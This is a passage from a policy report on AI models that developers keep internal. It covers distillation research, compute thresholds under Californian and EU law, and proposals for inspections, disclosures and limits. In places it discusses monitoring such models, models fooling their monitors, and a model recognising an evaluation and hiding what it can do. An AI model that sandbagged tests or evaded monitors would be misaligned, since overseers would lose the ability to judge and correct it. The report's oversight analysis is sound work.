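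The effect is largest when a correct answer is easy to recognise, as with a proof or a program that has to pass a test. Suppose a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts. A customer who pays for one attempt will almost certainly get a failure. A company that makes 100 independent attempts and checks each one has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of finding a correct answer. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents at once on Navier–Stokes. In its public tests, METR runs a model six times on each task and limits the time and the amount of text the model can produce in each run.

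Customers can close some of this gap by paying for more computation. A rich enough customer could run thousands of copies of a released model, and companies already sell versions that use more computation on each answer. These versions do not always score clearly higher on public measures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is about one point above the ordinary GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, which is well within the margin of error. If eight points take four months, one point is worth a little over two weeks of progress.

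Outsiders don't know how much computing power a company devotes to its own work. Charnock and colleagues think that knowing the share of internal inference that goes to internal models would help people predict what those models can do. Without that figure, a forecaster who knew the exact release lag could still badly misjudge how far ahead unreleased models are.

### What the mathematics and the cryptography gave away

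Sometimes a company reveals an unreleased model's strength by publishing what it produced. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November the unreleased research version of Claude produced its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

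A proof is useful evidence about an internal model because people can check it without access to the model, as they could with OpenAI's unit distance result. A proof also helps date an ability. This one shows that some model inside OpenAI could produce such a result by May.

It is difficult to estimate from these results how many months internal models are ahead. Counting the months until a released model solves the same problem is unreliable, because later models may have been trained on the published proof, and the company may have spent far more computing power on the original than any customer would. A finished proof also doesn't show how much people steered the model. The results are strong evidence that internal models are better than released ones, but they don't show whether the lead is six weeks or six months.

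The cryptography announcement gave outsiders less to check. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) described the weaknesses as posing no immediate threat to the public, but named no algorithms and withheld the methods. Secrecy is sensible here because a published attack would help thieves long before everyone had replaced the vulnerable systems. But it also leaves the public with almost no way to judge how capable these models are, beyond evidence that they are very capable.

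Governments knew more, and the American government knew first, because the companies told it before they told the public. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about the discovery from the United States, and confirmed that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. A government without such a close relationship with Washington might have found out from the news.

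Two rivals made such discoveries separately and were ready to announce them together, which suggests that their internal models were at a similar level. This fits the view that no company stays far ahead of its competitors for long. It is much less reassuring for customers and regulators, because both companies' internal models could still be well ahead of anything they sell.

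## What a released derivative reveals about the model behind it

Anyone can test a derivative that a company sells, and its scores give some information about the teacher model the company kept, though probably less than most people would guess. A strong derivative suggests an at least fairly strong teacher, but a mediocre derivative may have had a mediocre teacher or an excellent one. Published research on distillation gives outsiders no dependable way to tell which. Some legal thresholds add to the problem because they depend on the size of the model on sale.

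### How training pulls a student towards its teacher

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to find out what determines a student's quality. They used the standard form of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of one) a raw score called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities. If the teacher's logit for token a is t(a), its probability for that token is

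p(a) = exp(t(a)/τ) / Σ exp(t(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top tokens, and a higher τ spreads them more evenly. The student's probability q(a) comes from its own logits in the same way. At each position in the text, the distillation loss is

distillation loss = −τ² Σ p(a) log q(a)

with the sum over every token a. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor τ² stops the training signal from shrinking as the temperature rises. Developers can combine this loss with two others:

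total loss = (1 − λ) × next-token loss + λ × distillation loss + λ_Z × stability penalty

The next-token loss is the usual −log q for the token that came next. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student learns from the teacher and how much from the text. The stability penalty, weighted by λ_Z, discourages extreme logits. Busbridge and colleagues set λ and τ to 1 in their main experiments, so students learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

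Suppose the teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5, "couch" 0.4 and a third word 0.1. One student copies these numbers exactly, and another gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The first student has the lower distillation loss (0.94 against 1.55), but if the next word in the text is "sofa", the second has the lower ordinary loss (0.11 against 0.69).

An outsider can measure how well a commercial student model predicts ordinary text or performs on a benchmark, but cannot calculate its distillation loss, which depends on the teacher's probabilities.

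### Two teachers, one score

From 697 training runs, Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts this visible result. Let S be the student's loss on ordinary text and T the teacher's, with lower numbers better. Then

S = T + T^(−c0) × [1 + (T/(d × S₀))^(1/f)]^(−c1 × f) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and S₀ is the loss the same student would reach on the same amount of text without a teacher. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The teacher's size and training data do not appear, because the study found that they matter only through T.

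In the formula, T is the loss of a student that imitated its teacher perfectly. Everything after the plus sign is the loss added by imperfect imitation, which falls with a bigger student or more data but rises as the teacher gets better. The table uses the study's constants for a student with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training. Without a teacher, that student would reach a loss of about 2.37.

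| Teacher's loss | Cost of imperfect imitation | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0.12 | 2.32 |
| 2.09 | 0.20 | 2.29 |
| 2.00 | 0.28 | 2.28 |
| 1.70 | 0.55 | 2.25 |
| 1.50 | 0.79 | 2.29 |

The teachers with losses of 2.09 and 1.50 produce equally good students, but they differ enormously in size. According to the study's companion formula for ordinary training, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 4.5 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.09 and roughly 1.8 trillion to reach 1.50. So the student's score sets no useful upper limit on the teacher.

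These numbers extrapolate far beyond the study's data, so the exact figure of 1.8 trillion deserves little trust. The two strongest teachers in the table are better than any in the study, and the formula was fitted only to students with losses above 2.3. But the experiments showed the same pattern, known as the capacity gap. With ten teachers and students of five sizes, better teachers helped up to a point and then made some students worse. As the teachers improved, the students' probabilities drifted further from theirs, and eventually this outweighed the benefit of a better example. The study also includes a proof that the effect can occur in a simple mathematical model of learning, where the student cannot represent everything the teacher can.

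The formula's typical error is up to about 1%, or roughly 0.02 on these losses. Even an auditor who knew the formula, the student's size and its training budget could not reliably tell a student taught by the 2.00 model from one taught by the 1.50 model. In practice, the training budget is often secret. With 100 billion training tokens instead of 20 billion, the weakest teacher in the table would produce a student with a loss of 2.25, as good as any student the formula allows at 20 billion.

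The student's score is a reasonable rough minimum for the teacher's if the student is smaller and got most of its skill from the teacher. A developer selling a cheap derivative will normally make it smaller than its teacher, but the second condition may fail if the student went through a lot of reinforcement learning afterwards. In the experiments, some students that were larger than their teachers beat them when training data was limited, even though the formula seems to permit treating the student's score as a minimum because its imitation term is never negative.

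### Students that learn from written answers

The formula applies to students trained on the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) restates the capacity gap but notes this limit, and Busbridge and colleagues could not be sure that their results carry over to students trained on text the teacher wrote. Experiments that train students on the teacher's written answers are therefore a better guide to many current derivatives.

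Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teachers write out solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They trained five students on each teacher's solutions, repeated the process three times and averaged the scores on four mathematics tests. These are some of the results for one student, Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score |
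|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 52.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 35.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 47.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 20 points higher than Magistral-Small, but its student was no better than Magistral-Small's. Across all 11 teachers, the correlation between the teacher's score and this student's score is about 0.34, and it falls to roughly zero if Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus is excluded. Eleven teachers are too few for a precise estimate, but ranking these teachers by their students' scores would have been very inaccurate.

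A different measure predicted the students' results much better. It compares how surprising the teacher's text is to the student with how highly the student ranks the words in it, and its average correlation with the students' final scores had an absolute value of 0.86. The most effective text was unfamiliar to the student but not too hard for it to learn from. To calculate the measure, an outsider would need the teacher's solutions and the student as it was before training, and companies rarely publish either.

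Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that researchers have overstated the capacity gap. They reran earlier experiments on mathematics and found that distillation usually made students worse, so those experiments mostly compared how much it harmed them. Earlier work had also excluded every problem that only the stronger teacher could solve, which removed much of the reason for using a stronger teacher.

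They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which students had a lot to learn, and kept every correct solution from each teacher. When they compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one, distillation worked on 11 of the tasks, and the capacity gap appeared in eight of those. When they compared a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length, the capacity gap appeared in only two of ten. Where the teachers differed greatly in ability, the stronger teacher's students were better than the weaker teacher's or about as good.

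This result is useful to a developer choosing a teacher, and it makes a strong student some evidence of a strong teacher, but it helps an overseer less. If a stronger teacher's student is only "about as good" as a weaker teacher's, an overseer can't tell from the student that the teacher was stronger. The advantage also came mainly from the stronger teacher solving more problems, which supplied more examples. A developer with a weaker teacher could get some of the same benefit by having it attempt many more problems. The test sets were small, and most results came from single runs.

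*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that matching a teacher's benchmark score does not show that a student model kept the teacher's other abilities, such as using tools in the same way or declining to answer when unsure. A company could distill a model that is very good at hacking into one that only summarises contracts. Customers might find that the student summarises contracts as well as anything on the market, yet learn nothing about the teacher's hacking ability.

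### Recognising a teacher by its grammar

Outsiders can sometimes work out which model taught a student model, which is easier than working out how good the teacher was. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) introduced a method that replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the old sofa" becomes article, adjective, noun, and looks for sequences that one teacher uses more than others. With five candidate teachers, the method's accuracy was well above the 20% expected from guessing, but it still made many errors.

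*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a method called SCOUT. It builds a grammatical profile of each candidate teacher from sequences of three to five parts of speech and drops the sequences that every candidate uses about equally. It then checks whether the student resembles one candidate more than the candidates' resemblance to one another would predict. If no candidate stands out, SCOUT can leave the teacher unidentified.

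The researchers tested SCOUT on 12 public models descended from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Other developers had trained these 12 models further, which might have erased the traces of DeepSeek-R1. SCOUT identified DeepSeek-R1 as the source of all 12 on each of four sets of test questions. The older method identified it for nine of the 12 on mathematics questions and for one of the 12 on conversation.

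But SCOUT needs every candidate teacher to answer the same questions, and outsiders cannot question an internal-only model. If the real teacher is missing from the list, SCOUT can at best return no verdict, which Jang and colleagues point out would not prove that no teacher existed. They also warn that successive versions of a model may write too similarly to tell apart. A student of an unreleased version could therefore look like a student of a released one. Someone with access to the internal model could use the method to check a developer's account of where a product came from, but the result would not show how strong the teacher is.

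### What Meta disclosed about Behemoth

When Meta named Behemoth as the teacher of Maverick and Scout, it also gave enough detail for a decent estimate of the model's scale. Behemoth used 288 billion of its nearly two trillion parameters for each token, and the training data ran to more than 30 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the active parameters times the tokens:

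6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

A participant in the forum discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* reached the same figure, which is about five times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and half of California's threshold for a frontier model. Meta also reported using 32,000 GPUs, each performing 390 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training would take about seven weeks, so the figures are at least consistent.

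Nobody could have inferred any of this from Maverick. Testers found Maverick disappointing, and later reports suggested that Behemoth, its teacher model, was too. Someone who judged Behemoth by Maverick would therefore have been right, but research on distillation suggests that this would have been partly luck.

Meta's benchmark claims for Behemoth are harder to rely on. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Meta had tuned particular models to do well on prominent benchmarks, reported those scores and released different models. Users could discover the difference for Maverick because they had the model, but they had no way to check Meta's claims about Behemoth. Meta released no new language model for a year afterwards.

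Meta was unusually open about its teacher model. Busbridge and colleagues mention several model families that developers made partly by distillation, including Google's Gemma, and note that developers train some large models only to serve as teachers. They found no reports of how developers chose the teacher's size. OpenAI describes its mini and nano models as smaller, faster versions of its flagship models. Customers can learn from this description how the models are related, but not how OpenAI made the smaller ones.

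Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether their internal models are related by distillation or fine-tuning to the ones they sell. This would help outsiders trace a fault from one generation to the next and judge what safety training an internal model probably had.

### A large teacher and a small student under American law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and does not release it. The company then trains a student model from scratch with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for 25 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, and sells only the student.

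The teacher makes the company a large frontier developer under SB 53, but the company must publish a transparency report only for a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The student was trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power needed to count as a frontier model. On the most natural reading, the company could sell students like this one for years without owing a transparency report on them or the teacher.

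The legislature seems to have chosen this result. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill. The bill it analysed encourages, but does not require, developers to report safety incidents involving smaller models. The company might therefore not tell California if the student did something alarming while a customer was using it.

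A student trained on the teacher's answers is a new network with its own weights, so a regulator would have a weak case for calling it a modified version of the teacher. The case would be much stronger if the company had made the student by cutting parameters out of the teacher and retraining the rest, because SB 53 counts the original training along with later changes. Of two products with the same price and abilities, one could therefore count as a modified version and the other not, because of how engineers built them. Each company's framework must explain how it decides that a modification is big enough to need a new report, so the company makes that judgment first.

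An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model cost enough to produce. The final act appears to have dropped that clause, since it adopts California's definitions. If so, the company would not owe New York a transparency report on the distilled model either.

### Whose computing power counts in the EU

The student's own training is also well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. However, Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in a model's training total. Text that a teacher generates for its student to learn from is synthetic data, so at least some of the teacher's compute should count towards the student's total.

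Busbridge and colleagues faced the same accounting problem when they asked whether distillation saves money. Their answer depended on whether they counted the compute used to run the teacher, to train it, both or neither as part of the student's total. The legal result here depends on the same choices. Suppose the teacher has two trillion active parameters. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so scoring all 20 trillion tokens of the student's training data takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

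| Computing power charged to the student | Total | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Its own training, plus running the teacher | about 8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Both of those, plus training the teacher | about 6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The middle row seems closest to the recital, which mentions generating the data but not building the model that generates it. Even under that reading, the total depends on how the teacher is used. If it wrote one trillion tokens of training text instead of scoring 20 trillion, it would add only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 7 × 10^24. The student would cross the EU's threshold once the teacher had written about 1.75 trillion tokens. It is also unclear whether scoring existing text counts as generating data, though the student learns from the scores in much the same way.

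Llama 4 shows how hard it could be to attribute computation to a teacher model or its student. Meta trained Maverick on Behemoth's outputs while Behemoth was still training, so for most of the data, a single run of Behemoth served both models. A developer could reasonably count that computation only toward Behemoth's training, while a regulator could just as reasonably count it toward both models.

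The threshold is only a presumption, and the AI Office can decide that a model below it poses systemic risk. The office would need a reason to examine a student model. The student's performance might be one, but the existence of a far stronger teacher would probably interest the office more, and the developer may be the only one that knows the teacher exists.

If the student does count as a systemic-risk model, a developer that has signed the Code of Practice may still not have to hire an external evaluator. The Code waives that requirement for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Scoring lower than a teacher the company has already assessed does not make a student safer, because distillation can lose caution as well as skill. The developer would therefore need to test the student's behaviour directly before relying on the teacher's assessment.

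## Proposals for overseeing unreleased models, and what they would cost

To oversee a teacher model that its developer never releases, an outsider first has to learn that the model exists, then find out what it can do and how the company uses it, and check the company's answers. Most proposals solve only some of these problems. Checking the answers is the expensive part, because it takes skilled people with access to the company's systems.

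### Questions for developers

Charnock and colleagues wrote a set of questions for developers about the models their staff use. Developers would publish a general summary of their answers and share the sensitive details in confidence with regulators or trusted evaluators.

| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose | For the public | In confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether its products are distilled from an internal model; benchmark scores; the share of internal inference that goes to internal models | Rough figures; family relationships after a short delay | Family relationships at once; exact use of computing power |
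| Usage | What the models work on; how long they run without human steering; the share of changes to training pipelines that human experts review | General descriptions, such as "coding assistance" | Which training pipelines the models work in, and how freely |
| Safety mitigations | How staff monitor the models; whether the company has tried to get a model to fool its monitors | General or redacted accounts | Details of particular safeguards |
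| Governance | Forbidden uses; planned responses to bad behaviour; who has access | Summaries of policies | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Some of these figures would be revealing even with little context. If human experts reviewed 80% of changes to a company's training pipeline in March and 20% in September, a regulator would know that the company either had started trusting its models to build their successors or no longer had enough reviewers to keep up.

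Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes that whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it should explain why this is safe, in addition to answering questions. The guide's single format is meant to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU's code of practice. To save work, a report can usually cover only the most capable or highest-risk internal model. That is sensible, but the company has to know which model is the riskiest. OpenAI's research model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI might not have identified it as the riskiest before the attack on Hugging Face.

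Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a developer has to compile an inventory of its internal models, yet they do not include a request for that inventory in their questions. They considered asking how many internal deployments were active and how long each had been running, but gave this a lower priority. That seems a mistake, since a regulator first needs to find out which models exist, and a developer that had already compiled the inventory could hand it over at almost no extra cost.

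As a precedent for registering unreleased models, Stix and colleagues point to American rules that require laboratories to register before they possess certain dangerous biological agents, even if nobody is selling them. Officials can list those agents in advance, but a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it. A register of models would therefore have to use a rougher test, such as training compute.

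The risk that disclosure will encourage racing is a more serious objection than the paperwork, and it is why Charnock and colleagues would keep exact figures on computing power confidential. They also acknowledge that a company required to publish its weaknesses may stop looking for them. Confidential reviews would reduce this risk, though a regulator could still act on what it read. Confidentiality would also leave even fewer people able to spot a false answer.

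### When the duties should begin

California's law lets each company decide when internal use has become "extensive". Kwon and Casper compare other options without endorsing any. One is to base duties on what a system does, so that they begin once a company relies on it for consequential work, connects it to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's hacking test would have met the last condition, whether the company called the work research or use.

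The weakness of this trigger is that regulators would depend on the company to report what its systems were doing. A limit on cumulative inference compute, the total computing power a company has used to run a model, would be easier to check. The company could use a new model freely up to the limit, but would then have to meet the legal requirements to keep using it. The limit would also cap how much a company could use a valuable model before securing it properly.

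Kwon and Casper do not propose a specific limit. Suppose it were 10^25 FLOP and the model had two trillion active parameters. Each token would take about 4 × 10^12 FLOP, so the company could process 2.5 trillion tokens before its duties began.

| Use of the model | Tokens | When it reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring text to train a student | 20 trillion in total | An eighth of the way through |
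| 1,000 engineers using 10 million tokens a day each | 10 billion a day | After 250 days |
| A hacking test with 1,200 agents using 10 million tokens each | 12 billion in total | Never; it uses about 0.5% of the limit |

This limit would quickly cover a teacher model, but it would miss a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Kwon and Casper concede that such thresholds may not correspond to risk. A law could use both triggers, so that duties applied automatically after heavy use, or from the first token if a company switched off safeguards.

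Regulators could also require a new assessment when a model shows a particular ability, such as sophisticated deception or advanced skill in biology. The main objection is that a company could train its model to get the right result on the test. Evaluators could make this harder by keeping their tests secret, although a model that recognises a test might still hide what it can do.

### Inspectors, and where the precedents fail

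Kwon and Casper's most demanding option would replace occasional assessments with continuous records. A developer would log every change to a system, every evaluation of its abilities and every incident, and regulators could inspect the logs periodically. If engineers retrained a model a little each day, an inspector could add up the changes instead of accepting the company's view that each was too small to matter.

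Drug regulation shows how a government can get information before a product goes on sale. Before an American company tests a new drug on people, it must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a detailed plan. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, and the company must keep reporting during the trial. The FDA therefore knows the company's plans for the drug before the trial begins and learns about its effects on patients as the trial proceeds.

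The FDA's oversight of experimental drugs would be hard to copy for internal AI models. A drug stays chemically the same throughout a trial, while a developer may retrain its model every day. The FDA can compare a drug company's results with records kept by the patients' doctors, but an AI developer holds all the records of its internal model. A drug company also needs the FDA's approval before it can earn anything from a drug, whereas a developer can profit from using a model internally without seeking permission to sell it.

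Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a reactor can harm people who never buy its electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, where they can see monitoring data in real time instead of relying on the operator's summary. But engineers know which temperatures and pressures are safe in a reactor, and instruments measure both. An inspector at an AI company could see what a model had done but would have to judge what it meant, because no instrument measures whether a model is scheming. An AI company can also copy a model to another site overnight, which a plant operator can't do with a reactor.

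Few people can make that judgement, and AI companies already employ many of them. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drugs have faced similar problems and built the expertise they needed. The evaluators now working with Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that even a team of six can do useful work, although neither company is required to let its team stay.

METR wants outside evaluators to periodically assess the risks from internal use at every frontier developer, even if the developer isn't releasing a new model. But METR's pilot let companies withdraw without saying so publicly, so the public could learn who had refused only if the law required companies to take part or to disclose that they hadn't.

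Stix and colleagues propose that the company do much of the checking itself. Their prototype has a team that manages internal deployment and a board that oversees it. Tripwires, warning signs agreed in advance, would trigger a response, and usage policies would control who could use a model and for what. The company would also prepare for disasters and share selected information with certain outsiders. It would tell the public little, because Stix and colleagues worry that publicity would speed up the AI race.

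One objection to an internal board is that the company would be supervising itself, but such a board can act within hours, long before a regulator reads a quarterly report. When a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the hacking test on 27 June, they decided they did not need to stop it. A tripwire could have sent that decision to a board with no stake in finishing the test. It is impossible to know whether the board would have decided differently, and one chosen by the company might well have agreed with the staff.

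Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, are more worried about foreign governments stealing or sabotaging internal models. They want the American government to evaluate more of these models and give companies intelligence about attackers. They also want developers to adopt security practices from nuclear and biological research. Every official who learns about a model becomes another possible source of leaks, but companies are unlikely to withstand attacks by states alone, and an intelligence agency may see an attack coming that the company cannot. This plan would do little for Europeans, who would know only what the American government chose to tell them.

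The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft US bill, would formally establish CAISI, the federal testing body, within the Commerce Department, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. That would give government evaluators a firmer legal position. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, thinks voluntary reports have already proved insufficient. He wants mandatory incident reports, and investigators with the power to follow them up.

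### Limits on training

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, proposes limits that would apply while a company is still training a model. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Each company now writes its own policy on when a model is too dangerous to develop further. He wants to turn these policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. The enforcers would need evidence about models still in training, so they could know about a model before the company's staff came to depend on it.

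Pachocki does not specify how high the bar should be. He also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chain of thought, which has been its main way of checking how they behave in new situations. If companies could continue only while they trusted their monitoring, they might have to stop fairly soon. He seems willing to accept this, since he expects concerns about monitoring to increasingly hold back progress and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared limits exist.

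The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI published the essay on the same day as its figures on faster automated research, three days after launching Astra. The timing was awkward, but it doesn't refute the proposal. Pachocki says OpenAI pursues self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and a limit on every company would weaken that reason. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, staff from competing companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, had asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly feel unable to slow down safely on their own.

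Foreign developers are a harder problem. Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that defenders will need powerful AI against other people's dangerous AI. If one country ignored the limit, the countries that obeyed it could have weaker defences. He therefore wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on an agreement that does not yet exist.

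Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across many fields or could overpower humanity, and would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then have to send the department their plans before starting work on a model, and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The government would therefore learn about a model earlier than under any other proposal here. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, according to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

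The bill also applies to internal use, since it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw models already in use, and notes that the sponsors said today's AI could automate research. Casar has since called for a narrower bill against self-improving AI, but when asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the original bill.

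ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice medical advances, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs. This only partly answers the objection, because the paused models might be the ones most likely to produce those breakthroughs. Others objected to a pause at home without an international agreement. Casar answered that no other industry relies on companies' voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address foreign competitors. Sanders and Casar propose to deal with those competitors by seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using policies such as export controls, which might slow foreign developers without stopping them.

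The ban could also discourage companies from testing their models. A developer that found a precursor trait would have evidence that it was breaking the law, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so refusing to test might be no defence. But a prosecutor would first have to find out about the model, perhaps with help from AI company employees, several of whom support the bill. The bill is unlikely to pass the current Congress.

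The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Would outsiders know the model exists? | What it can do? | How the company uses it? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular disclosure | Indirectly, because developers need not list their models | Yes, from scores and comparisons with products | Yes, mostly in confidence | Nobody, unless an evaluator gets access |
| Limit on inference compute | Yes, once use reaches the limit | No | How much, but not for what | Whoever can measure the computing |
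| Continuous logs and inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulators or auditors |
| Internal oversight board | A few selected outsiders might | The same | The same | The company's own board |
| More government evaluations | Yes, in Washington | Yes | Partly | Federal testers |
| Periodic assessment of companies | Yes, at least for the most capable | Yes | Yes | Outside evaluators |
| Mandatory safety bars | Yes, during training | Enough to apply the bar | Not necessarily | Auditors, governments or an international body |
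| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes, before development | Yes | Partly | A new federal department |

### The company that sells only students

Continuous logs with inspections would probably reveal the most without stopping research. The company in the earlier example trained a teacher with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and sells only a student trained with 3 × 10^24. On the most natural reading of California's law, it owes the public no transparency report on either model. Inspectors would probably learn more about both if the company had to keep full logs, let them read those logs and answer Charnock and colleagues' questions.

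The inspectors would probably find the teacher model on their first visit, because its training run would be far larger than anything else in the records. They would also see from the logs whether the teacher had scored all of the student model's training text or only written some of it, which outsiders could not otherwise know. This difference could decide whether the student crossed the EU's compute threshold.

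Inspectors could test whether the logs were complete by comparing the computing they record with the capacity of the company's chips. If the teacher scored all of the student's text, training both models and running the teacher would take about 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If the chips could have performed 9 × 10^26 FLOP in the same period, more than a third of their capacity would be unexplained. Idle chips, failed experiments and customers' requests might account for the difference, but the company would have to show that they did.

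This check would catch a second large model but not a small change to the first. Fine-tuning the teacher with a thousandth of its original compute would take 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 0.1% of the total. That could be enough to make a cautious model comply with any request. Inspectors would have to rely on the company's record of changes, or on an employee telling them a record was missing.

The inspectors' most important discovery might be that engineers had been using the teacher since spring to write training code for its successor, and that human experts had reviewed only one change in five. The inspectors could learn this from the logs, but not from any amount of testing on the student. They still would not know whether the teacher was trustworthy, but they would know which of its work to examine first.

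The public would learn much less, perhaps only that the company's product came from a stronger internal model and roughly where that model was stronger. Even this information could attract thieves and encourage rivals to copy the strategy, which is a reason to delay publishing it by some months.

To make companies cooperate, Kwon and Casper suggest fines that rise with revenue, restrictions on releasing products until internal use complies with the rules, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models. Restricting releases would put strong pressure on this company, because all its income comes from students. It would have no effect on a developer like Safe Superintelligence while that developer had nothing to sell, and a fine based on revenue might be close to zero. Of the three penalties, only personal liability would put much pressure on such a company.
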